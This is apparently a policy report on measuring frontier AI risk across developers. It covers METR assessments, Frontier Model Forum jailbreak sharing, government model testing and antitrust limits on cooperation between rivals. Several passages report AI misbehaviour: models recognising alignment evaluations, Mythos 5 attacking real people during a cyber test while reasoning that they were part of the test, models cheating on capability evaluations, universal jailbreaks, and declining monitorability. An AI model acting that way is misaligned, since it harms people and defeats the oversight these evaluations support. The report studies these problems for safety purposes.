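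METR, which depends on good relationships with companies, also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Many careful editors would cut such claims anyway, so readers can't tell how much of METR's restraint came from ordinary caution and how much from wanting to keep working with the companies. One commenter on METR's summary thought that the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation.

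This pressure probably doesn't come mainly from money. METR does not accept payment from companies for its evaluations, though they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Donors can pay for more staff, but they can't give METR access to a company's internal models.

### Whether METR has repeated it

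METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 but does not appear to have published a second industry-wide report by early December. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second risk assessment exercise, from August to October. METR also now names Amazon, alongside the original four companies, as a past partner in piloting such assessments. But its publications from this autumn mostly cover one company at a time.

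These studies go deeper than the pilot did. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). The first to appear, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives METR's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can therefore check less of METR's reasoning than its access might suggest.

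METR's in-depth studies of single companies could still lead to an aggregate assessment if it repeated them at other companies. Its current proposal asks developers to let it investigate three things: their internal incidents and whether training might hide worse misalignment, whether their agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up their research. Answers to the same questions from five companies would be much easier to combine than risk reports that the five companies each designed for themselves.

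Timing would matter, though. METR published its test of Anthropic's monitoring in March and, in October, a similar test of OpenAI's, which it carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Models changed so much in those seven months that a difference between the two results might reflect when each test was done more than which company was tested.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should focus on producing and publishing evidence. Companies' current safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, and an evaluator's verdict without the evidence behind it would not help other companies copy what works. Publication also lets outside scientists judge the quality of the evaluator's work. It matters even more for an industry total, which readers can't reconstruct without the evidence on each company. However, the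 November redactions suggest that the more informative the evidence is, the more companies will resist publishing it.

Independent assessors are better placed than any other existing body to apply one standard to several companies and notice what they have in common. If the method began to fail, fewer companies would probably take part in each new report, or redactions would increase. A clearer sign would be if a company later disclosed that a large rogue deployment had been running while METR was assessing that company.

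### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum lets developers exchange information directly and voluntarily. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that it still had the same six member firms. All the members at the time signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after the Forum spent a year working out the agreement's scope with their experts and lawyers (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

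Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models, including who may be behind them.
- Capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

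The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, which is the members' own account, reports that they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, both kinds of information the agreement covers. It says this has helped them make their models safer and more secure. A participant in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, pointed out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't examine whether or how the Forum enforces it.

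A web article titled *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, describes an April 2026 announcement that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models by training on the models' outputs. Such copying may affect safety, since a copy need not keep the original's safeguards. But the three companies also had a strong commercial motive to cooperate, because they stood to lose business from the copying. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that a company would tell its rivals if its own safeguards had failed.

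The exchange is of limited use for an aggregate account. It can reduce the risk from attackers who try one service after another, because when one company discovers a trick, the others can block it before the attacker reaches them. But it does not measure how much risk remains, since members share facts about particular weaknesses, and the three categories do not include the probability of a catastrophe or the number of people trying to cause one.

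Under the third category, someone who saw every member's reports could warn the other members when two models together covered an attack that neither covered alone. This apparently does not happen now, and the Forum has not announced that it looks for such combinations.

Governments may hear about some of these findings too. A May 2026 brief (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) describes how a developer might voluntarily tell officials about a new capability or early red-team results. The exchange could be informal, with both sides agreeing on what is useful. The Forum also wants clearer legal protection for companies that share information. An informal arrangement may encourage companies to speak early, but a government would struggle to add up what it heard, because each developer could choose different subjects and dates.

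Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports that a group called the Open Secure AI Alliance plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would be separate from the Forum members' exchange. A second exchange would help if it included developers outside the Forum. But if the two exchanges did not share with each other, each might hold only part of the evidence about the same attack.

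A failing exchange could look successful from outside, since members could keep meeting and signing agreements while sharing little of importance. The delay between a warning and a fix would be a better sign of whether the exchange was working. If a jailbreak reported by one member still worked on another member's model a month later, either the warning had not arrived or the second company had not acted on it. The Forum could publish the typical delay, and how many members had contributed reports, without describing any jailbreak. If one member submitted 36 of the 40 reports in a year, the other five members would either be unusually secure or be withholding reports.

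### When rivals test each other

Companies can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models. Each relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other's tests, and both published their results in August.

Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models would flatter users, try to preserve themselves or cooperate with misuse. It found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help in simulated misuse. OpenAI tested how Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 handled jailbreaks and conflicting instructions, and whether they would scheme or make up facts. In the tests for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's models declined far less often but gave more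 wrong answers.

The exercise ran the same tests on both companies' models, which separate company reports can't do. It also drew on staff who knew from their own work where such models tend to go wrong. Anthropic published a result favorable to its rival, which is some evidence of good faith.

But a company's tests may favor its own models, because its staff have had time to fix the problems those tests reveal. The 2025 exercise covered behavior in artificial situations. It did not estimate the chance of a catastrophe or examine the companies' internal models or the companies' security. The models it tested are now several generations old.

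Having developers test one another's models would be hard to extend to the whole industry. If five developers each tested the other four's models, that would take 20 sets of tests. Ten developers would need 90, whereas a single assessor would need only ten. Rivals might also go easy on one another in the hope of the same treatment. An independent evaluator could check for this by testing the same models afterward. If it repeatedly found serious faults that the rivals had not reported, then the companies' tests were too weak or their reports too lenient.

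### Public scorecards

Outside groups can grade companies without their permission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company a survey. Five replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Seven experts then graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results, with scores out of 4.3, and the grades in two areas.

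| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The index covers five companies that did not take part in METR's pilot, including three from China and one from France. It also comes out twice a year with mostly the same indicators, so readers can follow changes. Of the eight companies graded the previous winter, four received a lower overall grade this time and one received a higher grade. Two new indicators, on military use and on how companies respond to major safety incidents, may account for some of these changes.

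These grades measure how responsibly a company behaves, not how much danger it creates. A company with an F and a weak model may pose less risk than a company with a C+ and the most capable model in the world. The grades also can't be combined into a measure of total risk. The nine overall scores average about 1.27. If Mistral closed, the average would rise to about 1.39, although the risk to the world might hardly change. The risk might also change without affecting any grade, for example if millions of users moved from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's.

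Low grades are also ambiguous because a company can lose marks by not publishing its careful practices, as with the SaferAI researchers' scores for safety frameworks. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence, so a careful company that disagreed with the institute could lose marks. The seven reviewers weighted the evidence themselves, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of very different opinions.

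Scorecards put pressure on companies by making their practices easy to compare, but companies may respond by improving whatever the indicators measure. If grades rose for several years while serious incidents became no rarer relative to use, the higher grades would probably reflect better paperwork rather than greater safety. The institute already finds a similar gap between the reassuring public statements of the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI and their companies' conduct.

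Whoever keeps an account of AI risk across developers could use companies' low grades to decide whose models most need outside testing. In 2025, METR tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family without either company's involvement. Such tests can provide some of the missing evidence about capabilities, but only for models the public can already use.

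## Government assessments of combined capability and ecosystem monitoring

Several governments test frontier models, sometimes before release. Each test shows officials what one model can do. Assessing combined capability or monitoring the whole ecosystem would require results from many models, including old ones and open-weight ones. The UK comes closest to publishing this kind of information, while the US tests models under a secret framework.

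### Why testing models one at a time is not enough

Suppose an attacker must succeed at all three stages of an attack. Models A and B are closed, so people can use them only through their developers' services. Model C is open-weight. The table shows invented chances of success for an attacker who gets a model's full help.

| Model used | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | All three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
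| A (closed) | 90% | 20% | 60% | 11% |
| B (closed) | 30% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| C (open-weight) | 50% | 40% | 90% | 18% |
| Best model for each stage | 90% | 80% | 90% | 65% |

If a government blocks only models that give an attacker at least a 25 percent chance of success, models A, B and C all pass. But an attacker who uses A, then B, then C has a 65 percent chance. This figure is somewhat high because it assumes that the attacker knows which model to use at each stage and loses nothing by switching.

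Safeguards on the closed models help a great deal. If A and B block 90 percent of such requests and the attacker falls back on C whenever they do, the chance of success drops to about 21 percent, only slightly more than with C alone. But once people can download open-weight models as good as A at stage 1 and B at stage 2, an attacker has a 65 percent chance of success no matter what A and B block.

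Testing a closed model also gives a government some warning about future open-weight models. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyberattack tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. If a government discovers a dangerous capability in a closed model released in January, it might have only until May to prepare for an open-weight equivalent.

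Testing every combination would be slow, since ten models form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. A faster method is to score each model at each stage of the attack, then run the whole attack only with the most promising combination. This would miss cases where two models do better by working on the same stage, such as when one corrects the other's mistakes.

In its published work, AISI mostly tests one model at a time, but it has also studied what people can add to a model. In one experiment, better supporting software, including more tools for the model to use, raised a leading model's score on cyberattack tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. In October 2026, AISI published a study of whether coding agents could re-create specialized biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool does little to stop someone who has a good coding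 agent.

### What the UK publishes

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. Before then, the institute had mainly shared its results with government and AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It used several methods:

- automatically graded questions and tasks
- longer assignments, such as writing a laboratory protocol
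- simulated computer networks for agents to attack
- attempts by experts to break safeguards
- experiments comparing people who had AI help with people who had only the internet.

Measured by how long a human expert would need, the length of cyberattack tasks that models could complete half the time was doubling roughly every eight months. On 11 tasks related to self-replication, such as buying computing power, the success rate rose from under 5 percent for the best model of early 2023 to over 60 percent for two models by summer 2025.

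AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. This took an expert 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. But basic tricks that anyone could find still worked on some other recent models. More capable models were hardly any better at resisting attacks, so a model's score on capability tests can't be used to measure its safeguards.

Many of the charts follow the best model so far in each domain. This is more useful than an average for an aggregate account, because an attacker can choose the best model, but it still understates what an attacker could do by combining models.

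AISI withholds the names of the models and companies behind its results, along with the details of its most dangerous test tasks. It reports that one model's safeguards took about 40 times as long to break as another's, but doesn't identify either model. Whoever keeps an account of combined risk would need to receive those names in confidence to enter the results in a register. AISI also warns that it may underestimate what models can do, partly because it often can't fine-tune them as a determined attacker might.

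The official announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the trends report as a regular publication that makes no policy recommendations. A yearly edition would soon be out of date. The first covers models released up to October 2025, when models still struggled with the later steps of attacks on AISI's simulated networks. By December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network to date. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's cyber team ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards turned off, so the results show what the models can do but not how much help an ordinary customer would get.

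AISI's other December work is about a narrower kind of monitoring, in which software watches an AI agent and stops it before it causes harm. The monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-release model tests to track the properties that allow a monitor to catch an agent. They found that many of these were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

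### What the US tests and what it keeps secret

The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In late 2024, under its former name, it joined AISI in testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026, AISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed US models on cyberattack tasks.

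CAISI may publish less in future. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relays a June report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

Also in June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

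The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalized the voluntary AI testing framework. It did not release the document, the measures testers would use or the date companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

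The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages in September. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that they revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). In November, the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

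The framework could be a very good source for an aggregate account. If several companies submit their newest models within a few weeks of each other, the government can run the same tests on all of them and then test them in combination. But nothing public shows that it does this, or even that every company faces the same tests. The government may also know too little about open-weight models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies had read the framework, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

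There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and some questions would help attackers. But AISI protects its dangerous tasks and still publishes its methods and general results. The US could likewise publish the domains it tests, the number of models and developers it covers, and how often it finds serious problems.

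### Sharing results between governments

In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, adds that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a new model to AISI. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

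The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Even so, the episode shows how easily a national account could lose information about foreign models. AISI depends on US companies voluntarily giving it access to their models, and the newest models are most likely to change the total. The Straits Times also reports that the president's new AI task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This could give the federal government some of the incident data that now goes only to the states.

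Other cooperation has mostly been about methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national institutes, met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working on best practice for evaluations. A joint international exercise in 2025 tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. AISI has also agreed to cooperate with Germany and with Australia's AI Safety Institute. Common methods would let one country use another's results without repeating every test, but none of these arrangements appears to include a joint estimate of total risk.

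### Platforms that track many developers

Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in China, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform with a report on the third quarter of 2025. The platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that companies' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks, while one-time outside tests miss later changes. The platform covers more developers than METR's pilot with four companies, and it includes both Chinese and American companies. But METR had access to the companies' internal models and staff, which a platform relying on public access would lack.

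Trackers can also study how people use AI without records from developers. For the trends report, AISI examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI agents to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new interfaces let agents take actions such as transferring assets, rather than just read and analyze data. In 2026, AISI published a broader study of 177,000 agent tools. These studies show what agents could do with published tools, but they don't cover private tools and provide little evidence of how often people use the tools to cause harm.

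### A minimum monitoring panel

A basic panel, updated every quarter, could have five parts. The capability and safeguard measures should be separate for each domain, since a developer may protect its model well against biological misuse but poorly against cyberattacks.

| Part | What to record | Closest existing source |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Best single model and best combination, without safeguards | AISI's tests; Concordia AI's platform |
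| Safeguards | Share of harmful requests blocked; expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak | AISI's tests |
| Open-weight lag | Months behind the best closed model on a named test | AISI's cyber comparison |
| Volume of use | Users, requests and active agents | Developers' own records |
| Incidents | Events and near misses, and how each developer looks for them | Reports to California and the EU |

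Any estimate of the lag should name the test used, because the result varies by test. Using data from late 2025, AISI put the lag at four months on a general index of model ability, but at up to eight months on METR's tests of the length of tasks that models can complete.

The next table continues the example with models A, B and C. In October, a company releases D, an open-weight model that gives an attacker a 70 percent chance of success at stage 1, 45 percent at stage 2 and 75 percent at stage 3. The chance of completing all three stages is about 24 percent, which is just under the government's limit, so D passes.

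| Panel line | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, without safeguards | 18% | 24% |
| Best combination, with safeguards on A and B | 21% | 31% |
| Harmful requests that A and B block | 90% | 90% |
| Lag of open-weight models | 8 months | 5 months |
| Requests to A and B | 100 million | 150 million |
| Incidents | 4 | 7 |

Every model still passes on its own, but the best combination now gives an attacker more than a 25 percent chance of success. D is better than C at the first two stages, while C, which people can still download or already have, is better at the third. Together, these two open-weight models give an attacker a 28 percent chance, and occasional help from A and B raises it to 31 percent. Stricter filters on A and B could remove only those 3 additional percentage points.

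More harmful requests also get through, even though the filters are no worse. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the number that A and B fail to block rises from 1,000 to 1,500.

The incident count is the least informative line, because the increase from four to seven could easily be luck. Use rose by half, so the government should expect about six incidents at the old rate. If incidents are independent, there is a 39 percent chance of seven or more.

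Nobody can recall models C or D, so the government would have to strengthen defenses outside the models. If it could halve the attacker's chance of success at any one stage, for example by making a necessary material harder to buy, the chance that the whole attack succeeds would fall to about 16 percent.

### How the panel could mislead

Models may behave differently when they recognize a test. In one test described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If newer models behave well mainly because they suspect a test, the panel's results could improve while the real risk grows.

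Bad behavior in tests is hard to interpret too. During one of AISI's cyber tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models and recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence even when a model appears to think it is in a simulation.

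Capability scores can be too high or too low. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that cheats may score higher than its skills justify. Scores can be too low if testers limit the computing power a model can use on each task. AISI showed that raising these limits changes both the measured capability and how fast it appears to grow. A panel should therefore use the same limit every quarter or, if it changes the limit, report results at both the old and new ones.

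Tests also become too easy. If two models solve every task, the panel will show no difference between them, even if one is much more capable. Testers then need harder tasks, but a lower score on a new test doesn't mean the danger has fallen. National statisticians face a similar problem when they update the basket of goods in a price index. Like the statisticians, testers could run the old and new tests side by side for a quarter so that readers can connect the two series.

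Some quarters may have no results. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident. It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A panel should leave such gaps blank, since repeating the last figure would suggest that nothing had changed.

Internal models are a larger gap. Testing shortly before release reveals little about a model that a company has already used internally for months or never plans to release. To include these models in its assessment, a government would need either access like METR's or the internal-use summaries that developers send to California.

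Secrecy makes all these errors harder to find. If a government publishes only that the total has fallen, outside scientists can't tell whether safeguards improved, a new test was harder or a company stopped taking part. A government may also be reluctant to publish bad results about its own country's companies. A second national institute could confidentially rerun a sample of the tests and publish whether it got similar results. Testers could also release retired tasks, except those that would help an attacker.

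## What competition law allows developers to share and agree

A voluntary account of AI risk requires rival companies to cooperate, and competition law limits that cooperation. Giving risk data to a neutral body is usually defensible. Agreeing on a common risk limit carries more legal risk, and an agreement to delay products may be illegal whatever the companies' motive. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged agreement to slow AI development.

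### How US law treats sharing, limits and delays

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer that decides by itself to delay a model doesn't violate Section 1, because there is no agreement. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal in themselves, including fixing prices, dividing up customers and restricting output. They judge most others under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The defendants can then show that it also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

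Courts usually apply the rule of reason to exchanges of information. They consider how concentrated the market is and whether the information is current, specific to one company and unavailable to the public. A developer's estimate of last year's risk from a public model reveals little about how it plans to compete, unlike the capabilities and launch date of an unreleased model. If one developer learned that a rival had nothing better coming for six months, it could postpone its own upgrade without losing customers. A neutral body can prevent this by keeping each company's data from the others. But rivals that use the body to pass messages get no legal protection from it, because companies can also conspire through an intermediary.

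A common risk limit can resemble a product safety standard, which courts also tend to judge under the rule of reason. Suppose four developers agree not to release any model with more than a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The agreement mainly sets a minimum quality if each developer can comply by improving a filter, but it restricts output if the only way to comply is to keep a model off the market. Dividing a total limit among developers is legally riskier still, because when risk grows with use, allocating shares of the risk is close to allocating shares of the market.

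Companies can also use safety standards to exclude a rival. Makers of steel electrical conduit once packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to give them immunity from antitrust law.

An agreement to delay products is the hardest to defend, because it openly restricts output. Safety is a weak defense under the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's ethics code barred engineers from competitive bidding, on the grounds that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous structures. The Court held that defendants can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing makes AI dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.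 They would have a better chance if they could show that their cooperation improved competition, for example through a shared safety test that let customers compare models.

Judges also have historical reasons to be wary. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest US carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used a joint program on pollution controls to delay those controls. The companies settled without a trial.

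### How EU law treats them

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and looser coordination between companies that restrict competition. Some agreements are unlawful by object, meaning that regulators don't have to prove any harmful effect, while others are unlawful only if they have such an effect. In either case, companies can claim an exemption if they prove that the agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. This offers a somewhat clearer route for safety arguments than US law does.

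Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a single one-way disclosure of sensitive information can be enough for a violation, because the Commission presumes that the rival receiving it will use it. The guidelines treat exchanges about future product features that matter to consumers as a restriction by object. Old or aggregated data are safer to share, though the age at which data count as old depends on how fast the market changes. The guidelines also recommend that companies use an independent third party, or a small team kept apart from their commercial staff, to handle sensitive data.

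The European Commission generally accepts common standards if any competitor can help write them, the process is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone has fair access to the result. Companies must also remain free to do better than the standard. In 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed on technical details of their exhaust-cleaning systems and so avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement. The case did not involve price-fixing. An AI risk limit would have the same flaw if developers also agreed not to make their models any safer than the limit required.

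A joint delay would run a high risk of being unlawful by object, because Article 101 lists limits on "technical development" among its examples of prohibited agreements. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. An exemption from US law would not protect a developer in Europe.

### The dispute in 2026

The current dispute began in June 2026, when Representative Bob Latta proposed an antitrust exemption for cooperation on AI security as an amendment to the annual defense bill. On July 23, he, Representative George Whitesides, and Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a revised version as a separate bill. Its sponsors presented it mainly as a defense against China. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) emphasizes distillation, the copying of American models by training on their outputs.

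On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems. He wrote that government mediation would help and that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly embraced the essay. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation.

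On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), Lehane cited the airline industry as a precedent. Airlines share safety data, but this supports pooling information about risks much more than agreeing on when to release a product. It is unclear from Lehane's remarks which of these the three companies were discussing.

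The lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, followed on September 18 in federal court in Northern California. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' responses as acceptance, and the discussion of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They want an injunction and treble damages, three times the loss they prove. For illustration, if the agreement had cost 20 million subscribers $5 each, the companies would owe $300 million.

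The plaintiffs first have to show an agreement. Under US law, similar statements or conduct by rivals are not enough, since each may have reached the same view independently. Lehane's confirmation of talks helps the plaintiffs, but talks about safety are not necessarily an agreement to slow down, and Lehane did not name SpaceXAI as a participant. The plaintiffs also have to prove they were harmed, for instance because the services they pay for improved more slowly. No court appears to have ruled on the claims by early December.

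Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. US law generally protects such requests even when companies make them together and the regulation would reduce competition. Developers can therefore jointly ask Congress for a limit that they would risk violating antitrust law by agreeing to among themselves.

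The administration opposed both the slowdown and the waiver. President Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a hoax on September 14. In October the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, well beyond the narrow waiver Amodei had described. The administration had supported some cooperation in April, when it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation.

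PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* lists the Senate version of the bill as referred to the Judiciary Committee. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The exemption does not appear to have become law by early December.

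### What the bill would allow

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could share information or assistance about listed AI security risks, and they could agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI in order to reduce those risks. The list covers:

- theft or threatening use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, including through distillation
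- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of the ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in ways that create a substantial risk of any of these
- weak protection against unauthorized access.

Giving risk estimates to a neutral body would fit the first kind of cooperation well, since the permitted purposes include identifying, evaluating and analyzing a listed risk. However, the list leaves out harmful manipulation, one of the four risks the EU's code covers. An account that included manipulation would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law for that part.

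A common risk limit would probably fall under the second kind if it restricted development or release. Before starting, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. The bill requires no approval or waiting period, so the restriction could begin the same day. The notice would be exempt from public records law, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn of the agreement.

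The exemption offers limited protection. A company would have to prove in court that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct served any other purpose. A plaintiff could argue that a delay also saved the company money or gave it time to catch up with a rival. Because the exemption is a defense, a company could still be sued and have to produce evidence. The Justice Department could also get an injunction by showing that the cooperation was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

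The bill doesn't protect information sharing that involves price-fixing, market division, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost data. This exclusion doesn't expressly cover agreed delays. A delay with one of those aims should fail the exclusive-purpose test anyway, but extending the exclusion to delays would remove any doubt.

The June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have required companies to notify both the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Either agency could have withdrawn the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The July version leaves out the FTC and requires the Justice Department to prove its case in court. This gives companies more certainty but weakens a safeguard against misuse.

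### The case for a statutory safe harbor

Schnabel and Crane, who developed an earlier proposal for such a law and advised the bill's sponsors, argue in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that legal uncertainty can deter even lawful cooperation. A researcher who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models may need to warn the others quickly, but a company lawyer can't easily tell whether a court would object to the warning. Small developers have the fewest resources for legal review and are not members of the Frontier Model Forum. The problem got worse in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them.

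The Forum's experience gives their argument some support. Meserole, its executive director, testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Schnabel and Crane point out that countering it might require companies to jointly limit early access to their new models, because a foreign developer needs to copy only one of several comparable models. Similarly, companies might want to give the government 90 days to test a model instead of 30, but each could fear losing customers if it did so alone.

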